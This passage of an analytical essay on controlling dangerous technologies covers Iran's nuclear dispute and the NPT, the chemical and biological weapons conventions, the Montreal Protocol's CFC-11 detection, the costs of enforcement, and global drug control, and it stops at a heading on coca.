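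On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that new action by the Council is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have a veto. Baruch had wanted to solve this problem in 1946. Yet the veto protected Iran only from new UN penalties, and it didn't stop the United States from using force outside the UN.

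Iran says that the attacks caused the loss of access, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning and that a state can't suspend its obligations. Both sides have a point. Iran was already withholding information before the attacks, but inspectors could still see its known stockpile. The attacks gave Iran a strong reason to hide the uranium, because disclosing its location would also show attackers where to strike.

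In late November 2026 Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chairman of parliament's national security committee said that bills to withdraw were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reported that another committee member had said in September that higher officials wanted to stay in, but that in the member's own opinion Iran should leave once it had a bomb, and not before. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, that Iran's leader hadn't authorised talks, and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged plants, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not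 authorized talks* (2026).

It is too early to say whether the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb by years or made one more likely, and the attacks almost certainly made this harder to find out. Other governments may also learn from which countries are attacked. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no bomb, and NATO aircraft helped to overthrow Libya's ruler eight years after he gave up his nuclear weapons programme. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it first tested a bomb. A government that already feared an attack could reasonably conclude that it should build a bomb in secret and announce it afterwards.

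### Two classes of state

India's government has long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty a form of nuclear apartheid, because it permits the bomb to the five countries that happened to test one before 1967 and forbids it to everyone else. The complaint is also about a broken promise, since the five agreed more than half a century ago to negotiate towards disarmament and all of them still have nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and China and France are expanding their arsenals, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

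Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that it often benefits states without the bomb the most. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whatever the United States does. Nearly every government has joined, and in 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. The world's stockpile has also shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to that than the treaty did.

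This is a good reason for a small country to stay in, but it doesn't make the inequality fair, because people can reasonably accept an unequal bargain when the alternative is worse. The defence also relies on the inequality being temporary, which is why many members care so much about the wording on disarmament.

The final draft at the review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 weakened that wording. It dropped a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026), as well as language on the urgency of disarmament and criticism of larger arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe how the five worked together to remove specific commitments, although they accused one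 another of secret tests and dangerous build-ups at the same conference.

The conference couldn't agree even on the weaker text. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and didn't put the document forward. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

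The treaty remains in force, and no member has left since North Korea. The failure therefore affects states' obligations less than their willingness to keep meeting them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain while the nuclear powers neglected their own.

### Suppression or monopoly

Whether the controls on nuclear weapons count as suppression or as the protection of a monopoly depends largely on what we take the best outcome to be. Four extra nuclear states is a fairly good result if the goal was to stop anyone beyond the original five from getting the bomb, but a much worse one if the goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The table applies the score for pollution treaties to these controls, using two guesses at how many states would have the bomb today without them.

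| Nuclear states without controls | Score if the best outcome is five | Score if the best outcome is none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

These scores reflect everything that held states back, including alliances and sanctions, so the treaty's own effect must be smaller. They also count states rather than weapons. In the treaty's first 16 years, while few new states were building bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union together added tens of thousands of weapons.

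In most of the world, though, nuclear weapons have been suppressed. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan had the scientists and money to build the bomb and faced real enemies, yet they have gone without it for decades. The sceptics' claim that competition forces states to adopt any decisive weapon is too strong. It holds up better for states that had dangerous rivals and no reliable protector, such as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

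The monopoly probably helped the controls to work. The United States could protect its allies and punish states that sought the bomb, and every additional nuclear state would have weakened its own position. It could enforce the rule without giving anything up. No state has ever put comparable pressure on the nuclear powers, itself included, to disarm. A ban that applied equally to the strongest states would be fairer, but it would have to work without an exempt state to enforce it. The only serious attempt to design such a ban for nuclear weapons ended in 1949.

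## When can a ban be checked and paid for? Chemical arms, germ weapons and ozone-depleting gases

The nuclear treaty exempts five of its members from its ban, but three other treaties apply their bans to every member, including the most powerful. Inspectors visit factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases relies mainly on trade rules, payments and measurements of the air. The results of the three treaties have differed greatly, partly because some technologies are much easier to check than others.

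### Why inspectors can see too little or too much

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that whether states manage to limit a military technology depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it.

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals a lot besides cheating. An inspector who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also learn how its power systems work and where to bomb it in a war. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two conditions the "dead zone" for arms control, because any inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat gives away too many secrets.

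| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states watch from outside, or restrict inspectors' visits |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Satellites since 1970, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: agreements nearly always fail |

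The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet launch sites, because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and pads as the missiles. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had become much larger and took off from well-known sites. American officials could now tell them apart from a distance. They stopped demanding inspections and agreed to limits.

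Early satellites had obvious purposes, but by the 1970s purposes were harder to tell, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also changed over these years, but the two countries signed a missile treaty in 1979, while the first round of anti-satellite talks was making no progress.

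Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found five in the dead zone. Only one of the five, biotechnology, produced an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no means of verification. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. They classified the technologies themselves, knowing which treaties had succeeded, which weakens their evidence. They also describe chemical and biological weapons in much the same way, with narrow military uses and civilian industries that reach into most of the economy, yet they put chemistry in an easier category. Quantity may explain the difference better. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which it has to make and store, but it can grow a stock of germs from a small sample when it wants one.

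### Declaring, inspecting and destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and forbids its 193 members to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

Each member must declare its weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The rules are strictest for substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and looser for phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War but is now used to make plastics. OPCW inspectors then visit to check that equipment and records match the declaration. The chemical industry helped shape these visits and won limits on them to protect its trade secrets.

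The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants that make none of the most worrying chemicals but that a government might convert to make them. If about 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, each has roughly a 3% chance of a visit in a given year and a 28% chance over ten years. That may deter a government from making weapons at a large declared plant, but a government wouldn't declare a secret plant, so these inspections wouldn't reach it.

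To find secret plants, any member may demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state can't refuse, but it may protect its secrets by covering sensitive equipment and negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The accuser might find nothing, expose its intelligence sources, and face a challenge in return.

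Destroying the declared weapons went much better. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were operating, watching through cameras, measuring flows and taking samples. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, all of which has been destroyed. Russia destroyed the last of its roughly 40,000 tonnes in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War are a separate problem, and about 25,000 of the 174,417 declared items still awaited destruction in January 2026.

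Not all of the 72,304 tonnes were destroyed because of the treaty. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, because the old munitions were dangerous to keep, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of what they had. But the treaty brought in the other countries that had chemical weapons, required the destruction of all remaining stocks, and let each side check that the other had kept its promise. The United States was able to have the head of the treaty's inspectorate, José Bustani, removed, but the inspectorate has still done more to disarm great powers than its nuclear counterpart.

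### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because it feared American air strikes. The United States had threatened them after an attack near Damascus that August killed more than 1,000 people, by American intelligence estimates. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States then pressed Syria to give up its weapons. Foreign governments removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, but President Bashar al-Assad's government kept some sarin and continued to use it, along with mustard gas and chlorine.

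Chlorine is especially hard to control because water companies need it. Sarin is easier to define as a weapon, but it takes up little room, which makes it easier to hide. If Syria had surrendered 99% of an arsenal of about 1,300 tonnes, it would still have had about 13 tonnes left.

Inspectors suspected the deception almost from the start. By May 2026 they had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They had 26 declared sites to check and information about more than 100 others. But knowing about the cheating didn't stop it, and Russia blocked action in the Security Council. In 2021 the other members of the OPCW imposed a mild penalty for gassing civilians by suspending Syria's voting rights.

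The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them into undeclared sites. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. In May inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. Russia still questions the findings against Assad and accuses the OPCW of politicising its work, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026).

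### Poison in small amounts

A system designed to find an army's stockpile is much less useful against an assassin. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, somebody smeared a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

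OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to the list of most restricted chemicals, but no practical number of factory inspections would find an amount small enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such a poisoning because it bans using any toxic chemical to kill, whether or not the chemical is on a list. But the OPCW has a standing mandate to identify culprits only in Syria. Its head told the Executive Council in March that the OPCW's secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative" over alleged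 chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, so members would have to ask it to act.

### Germ weapons and the missing inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to make or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory's legality therefore depends largely on what its staff intend, since the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty has only a small support office in Geneva. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

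The Soviet Union helped to write this treaty and then secretly broke it. In the 1970s it expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first thought this plausible, but he later led a team that mapped where the victims had been and reported in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

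By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had revealed the programme, after defecting to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, so it took about 20 years and a defector to establish the truth. Inspections might have helped, but perhaps not much. When British and American experts visited Soviet institutes in 1991, they saw equipment that looked suited to weapons, but their hosts gave civilian explanations for it.

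Negotiators began work on an inspection protocol in 1995. Their draft would have required states to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. These two objections correspond to the two sides of Vaynman and Volpe's dilemma. Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, but the talks collapsed, so nobody has been able to test this.

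In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, so any one country can block agreement on the remaining text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned whether verification should be legally binding. The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December. Even if it succeeds completely, it will produce only a scientific advisory body, a scheme for international cooperation and another group to discuss verification, and inspectors would still be years away at best.

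CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as people feared. A government that wants them now has to hide them. But the United States had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed. Germ weapons were also easier to give up than nuclear ones, yet the treaty failed to restrain the state that wanted them most.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

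Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that once cooled most refrigerators, propelled hairspray and expanded insulating foam. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

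Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries at first promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later meetings added more chemicals and set earlier deadlines, so that rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and taken over the industries that members gave up. The Protocol prevented this by restricting trade. Members could not import CFCs from non-members and eventually could not export CFCs to them either. They also agreed to stop importing non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported many such goods, joined in 1992.

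Poorer countries also wanted help with the cost of switching. China and India refused to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover the extra expense, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Seven rich and seven poorer countries sit on the committee that runs the fund, and if they have to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group. Because rich countries can't dictate terms on their own, the fund has a better claim to legitimacy than most bodies that distribute donors' money.

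The trade limits and the fund reinforce each other. Suppose a country would spend C a year to give up CFCs, the fund would pay F of that, and the country would lose T in exports if every other country were a member and refused its goods. If a share s of its export market has joined, it gains by joining when

s × T > C − F

With C at $50 million and T at $100 million, a country that gets no money from the fund joins once half its market has joined. If the fund pays $30 million, the country joins once a fifth has. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries, which can lead more of them to join. The economist Scott Barrett made a similar argument in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and thought the threat of trade limits worked so well that members hardly ever had to carry it out.

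Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Not everyone has complied. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States, where taxes and the approaching ban had made legal supplies expensive. Russia missed its deadline, and other governments helped pay to close its factories.

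### The atmosphere as an inspector

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but these emissions should fall every year.

Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions of CFC-11 without visiting a factory, because they know how fast the gas breaks down. The atmosphere holds about 5 million tonnes of it, and about 2% of that, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by 40,000 tonnes (0.8%) in a year, emissions must be 60,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 25,000 tonnes (0.5%), emissions must be 75,000 tonnes.

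Atmospheric CFC-11 declined by 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012 but by only 0.5% a year between 2014 and 2018, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel. The first public report of the problem, in 2018, put the increase in emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

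Stations closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded pollution blowing in from the mainland, and Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced it using computer models of the winds. They reported in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, Rigby's team put this at 40% to 60% of the global increase, or more. The scientific panel later estimated 60%, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody knows where the rest came from, because few parts of the world have stations close enough to tell.

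The most likely explanation was new production of CFC-11 for foam, since leaks from old products couldn't account for so much. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government also investigated, and authorities closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019).

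Emissions then fell quickly. In 2019 worldwide emissions were 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018, and eastern China's were about 10,000 tonnes below their average for 2014 to 2017. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode released between 120,000 and 440,000 extra tonnes, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years in most places and up to about three years over Antarctica. Foam made during those years may leak more later. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that China's emissions of a related gas, CFC-12, have continued to decline.

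China stopped most of the illegal production without any trade sanctions. It had little reason to defend a few small foam makers, and the evidence was public and hard to dispute. The measurements also avoided Vaynman and Volpe's dilemma. Because the banned gas drifted to their instruments, foreign scientists could detect the cheating without entering a Chinese factory or learning any trade secrets.

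This kind of detection only works for a technology that leaves a distinctive trace outside the building where it is made or used. It was also slow, since the rise in emissions that began in 2013 became public only five years later. Such a delay is tolerable when the damage builds up over decades, but detection this slow would be useless against a new virus.

### Why the ozone ban worked

One explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that countries would have cut CFCs anyway. The United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978, long before the treaty. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that giving up CFCs, even if no other country did, would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded in a 1997 paper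 that the cuts of the late 1980s looked much like those countries would have made in their own interest.

That explanation fits the early American cuts but fits China and India poorly, since both were planning to make many more refrigerators and held out for money. It is still a reason to be careful with the largest claims for the treaty. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, since CFCs also trap heat. But the estimate compares compliance with an extreme scenario in which CFC use kept growing without any control.

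Another explanation is that fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments had only a few firms to watch, and those firms could expect to profit from selling the replacements. The CFC-11 episode supports this explanation because the cheating involved small, scattered producers.

Cheap substitutes probably mattered more. The phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, was slower, even though it came under the same treaty and its production was just as concentrated in a handful of companies. Strawberry growers and other farmers found the alternatives less effective. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for its farmers for about another decade.

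But the threat of a ban gave companies a reason to develop substitutes for CFCs, and a common deadline assured them of customers. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Many uses of CFCs still had no adequate replacement on the market when governments signed the treaty.

The treaty's design seems to have mattered most for bringing in countries that had less to gain, and for spreading substitutes once they existed. Without substitutes, the ban would have been much harder to achieve. The fund could compensate a refrigerator maker fairly cheaply because the factory still made refrigerators after it changed gases. A country that gave up a technology with no substitute would lose all of the technology's benefits and would expect a much larger payment.

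## What does enforcement cost, and who pays? Inspection budgets and drug control

The ozone fund pays factories to switch gases, but a ban also requires money for inspectors, and for police, courts and prisons to deal with people who break the rules. If buyers still want the forbidden product, a black market brings violence, corruption and untested goods. A ban also deprives people of any benefits the technology would have brought, and monitoring reduces privacy even for people who never break a rule.

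Governments share the bill for international inspectors, and national taxpayers pay for police and prisons. Enforcement also harms prisoners, their families and people who live along smuggling routes. An international agency's budget covers only the inspectors, so it makes some bans look much cheaper than they are.

### The price of an inspectorate

The nuclear inspectorate plans to spend €171.4 million on verification in 2026, about 39% of its operating budget, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). It makes almost 3,000 field checks a year, so each costs about €57,000 on average, including laboratories and analysts. Members of the smaller chemical weapons inspectorate approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025).

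Even these small sums are hard to collect. The IAEA's members have frozen its budget without allowing for inflation, and the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, calculates that extending the freeze to 2027 would mean a second annual cut of 3.8%. The agency could then buy about 7% less than in 2025. According to an EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's dues.

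The United States and China are together supposed to pay 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both increasingly pay late. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column by two former Australian officials, calls the late payment bullying. The only penalty is losing a vote once a member is more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can put pressure on the inspectors by paying slowly.

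Thirty-two OPCW members are behind on their dues. The organisation planned 210 industrial inspections for 2026, fewer than the 241 a year that was normal before the pandemic, and India complained about this in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). Members have approved a return to 241 in 2027.

These budgets also leave out most of what governments themselves spend on enforcement. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its own chemical weapons, about a thousand times what the OPCW spends on verification in a year. Governments pay for the spies who find secret plants and the customs officers who stop forbidden exports, and when they impose sanctions, their own companies lose trade.

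### Few sites or many buyers

Inspection is cheap when there are few places to inspect. Suppose a technology requires a large plant, the world has 50 such plants, and inspectors visit each one every month. At €57,000 a visit, this would cost about €34 million a year. If the technology fitted in a garage and there were a million suitable garages, visiting each once a year would cost €57 billion and would probably catch very few people.

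A big plant also has an owner, a licence and an electricity bill, and its government has usually agreed to let inspectors in. In a black market, the buyer and seller both want to keep the deal secret, so neither reports it to the police. Arresting one seller may achieve little if another soon takes over the customers.

Bostrom's surveillance scheme, in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones around their neck, is the most expensive case. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. At that rate, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, roughly 5,000 times what the two inspectorates spend on verification.

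The $140 is a hypothetical price that assumes cameras, data storage and computing keep getting cheaper and software does nearly all the monitoring. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police and prisons, but this assumes the system works as intended.

Checking false alarms might be fairly cheap. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have 820,000 alarms to check. At 15 minutes each, about 26,000 officers could do it. Punishing the wrong people would do much more harm. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

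The $140 estimate also leaves out the loss of privacy. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that people who knew they were always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. One of his cheaper variants would put tags only on people who had already aroused concern. Another would build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but a later government could turn it on for its own reasons.

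### A ban with hundreds of millions of customers

Drug control is the longest-running attempt to ban products, and the means of making them, almost everywhere. The first treaty dates from 1912, and nearly every government has now joined three UN conventions. The 1961 convention restricts drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis to medicine and science. The 1971 convention covers others, including LSD and amphetamines. The 1988 convention requires governments to punish trafficking and to control chemicals used to make drugs, such as ephedrine, a cold remedy that can be turned into methamphetamine.

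A commission of 53 governments decides which drugs to restrict, with advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). A separate board of 13 experts, the International Narcotics Control Board, monitors compliance. It can demand explanations, criticise a government publicly and recommend that other countries stop trading medical drugs with it. It has no police and can't fine anyone. The board objected when Uruguay and Canada legalised recreational cannabis, but both countries went ahead.

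Much of the coercion has come from the United States, which since 1986 has had the legal power to withhold aid from countries it thinks are doing too little against drugs. But it no longer leads a united group. *The 2026 drugs 'omnibus' resolution* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the United States refused for months to negotiate, then forced a vote on the UN's main drugs resolution in November 2026 because of language on gender and development goals.

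About 331 million people used an illegal drug in 2024, or 6.2% of those aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% a decade earlier (UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026)). The number of users rose by 34%, partly because the population grew and the data improved, according to the head of research at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

Cannabis had 256 million users and opioids 63 million, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. Cocaine has grown fastest. Oman Observer's *UN report* says illegal production rose by more than a third in 2023, to a record 3,708 tons, and the number of users grew from 17 million to 25 million in ten years.

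Police and courts dealt with about 5.9 million people for drug offences in 2024, and courts convicted about 2.2 million, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*. About two-thirds of the 5.9 million were dealt with for using or possessing drugs. That is nearly 4 million people, even though the average user's risk in any one year is small, at roughly one in 85.

### How a crackdown can make sellers richer

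Seizing drugs and arresting sellers raises the price. The effect on sales and revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the price rises by a factor of m and the elasticity is ε, the quantity sold changes by a factor of m^(−ε) and sellers' revenue by a factor of m^(1−ε). The table shows the effect of doubling the price.

| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Sellers' revenue |
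|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 29% | Rises 41% |
| 1 | Falls 50% | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Falls 65% | Falls 29% |

Addicted users' demand may have a low elasticity, at least in the short run. In the first row, the crackdown reduces drug use, but criminals collect 41% more money. Some of that money covers lost shipments, higher pay for smugglers who take more risk, and bribes to more officials. The economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman argued in 2006 that a tax on a legal drug could raise the price just as much without wasting these resources, and the government would get the revenue. This works only up to a point, because a very high tax also creates smuggling.

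Punishing buyers can avoid this problem, because sellers' revenue falls when fewer people want to buy. But there are far more buyers than sellers, so the government has to punish many more people.

### The Taliban's poppy ban

In April 2022 the Taliban, who had taken over Afghanistan the previous August, banned opium poppies. Afghanistan was then producing about 80% of the world's illegal opium, according to KabulNow (2026). Most of the 2022 crop was already close to harvest, so the ban's effect appeared in 2023.

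| Harvest | Land under poppy (hectares) | Opium (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | Over 43,000 | Almost 1,500 |

For three years, the Taliban's drug ban was one of the most effective ever. It shows that a government with firm control of its territory can suppress a crop on which hundreds of thousands of people depend. But the Taliban weren't elected and tolerate no opposition, so their success is weak evidence of what a government that needed farmers' consent could do.

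Farmers paid most of the cost. Their income from opium fell from about $1.4 billion for the 2022 harvest, when news of the ban had pushed up prices, to about $110 million in 2023. It recovered somewhat in 2024 and then almost halved, according to UN News' *Afghanistan* (2025). Farmers interviewed for *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Traders and landowners who had opium in storage did better, because the price rose from a long-run average of about $100 a kilogram to $730 by June 2024, according to UNODC.

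High prices and poverty then led some farmers to plant poppy again. ABC News reported in October 2026 that farmers hid small plots among cereals or behind compound walls. In the southern province of Helmand, more than 90% of the poppy fields were hidden, according to Afghan Paper (2026), a Persian-language news site. UNODC said it was too early to tell whether the increase would last.

Afghan Paper also reported that farmers earned about $525 million from the 2026 harvest. In 2021, before the ban, they sold about 6,800 tons for about $425 million. Farmers as a group therefore earned more from less than a quarter as much opium, but the money went to different people, those best able to break the ban. About three-quarters of the land under poppy is now in the north-east, mainly in Badakhshan, while many farmers in Helmand who had relied on the crop lost their income.

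Displacement, the movement of a banned activity to somewhere less closely watched, was surprisingly small at first. If Afghanistan's 6,200 tons of opium were 80% of the world total in 2022, other countries produced about 1,550 tons. UNODC puts world production in 2025 at 2,100 tons, of which about 1,800 came from outside Afghanistan. Growers elsewhere had therefore added about 250 tons, or only about 4% of what Afghanistan had stopped producing. Displacement may now be increasing. Bjelica's team spoke to two Afghans who had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppies, and farmers seem to be expanding cultivation in both countries.

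Yet the ban had hardly reduced the number of opiate users by 2024. UNODC estimates that 0.57% of people used opiates that year, the same as in 2023 and only slightly below the 0.61% of 2020. Old stocks of Afghan opium kept the market supplied, and UNODC expected them to last until about the end of 2026. The ban may therefore only now be starting to affect users.

### From fields to laboratories

Some users and traffickers may switch to synthetic opioids, which can be much more dangerous than heroin, according to Amu TV (2026). Methamphetamine production in and around Afghanistan has also kept increasing since the ban, as The Star's *Opium farming in Afghanistan shrank by a fifth in 2025* (2025) reports. The ban may not explain all of that increase, since methamphetamine was already spreading.

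Synthetic drugs are harder to suppress than drugs made from crops because they don't require fields that satellites can see. Fentanyl is also about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a smuggler can carry the same number of doses in about a fiftieth of the weight. Enforcement that makes every kilogram riskier to carry therefore gives smugglers a reason to choose stronger drugs.

Chemists can also alter a molecule slightly to make a drug that isn't yet on the list. Traffickers were selling 755 such substances in 2024, including 118 that governments had never seen before. In March 2026 the UN commission added three synthetic drugs to its lists, including two potent opioids linked to fatal overdoses. At that pace the commission can't restrict new drugs as fast as chemists invent them, although many disappear from the market without UN action.

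### Coca and the cost of a uniform rule

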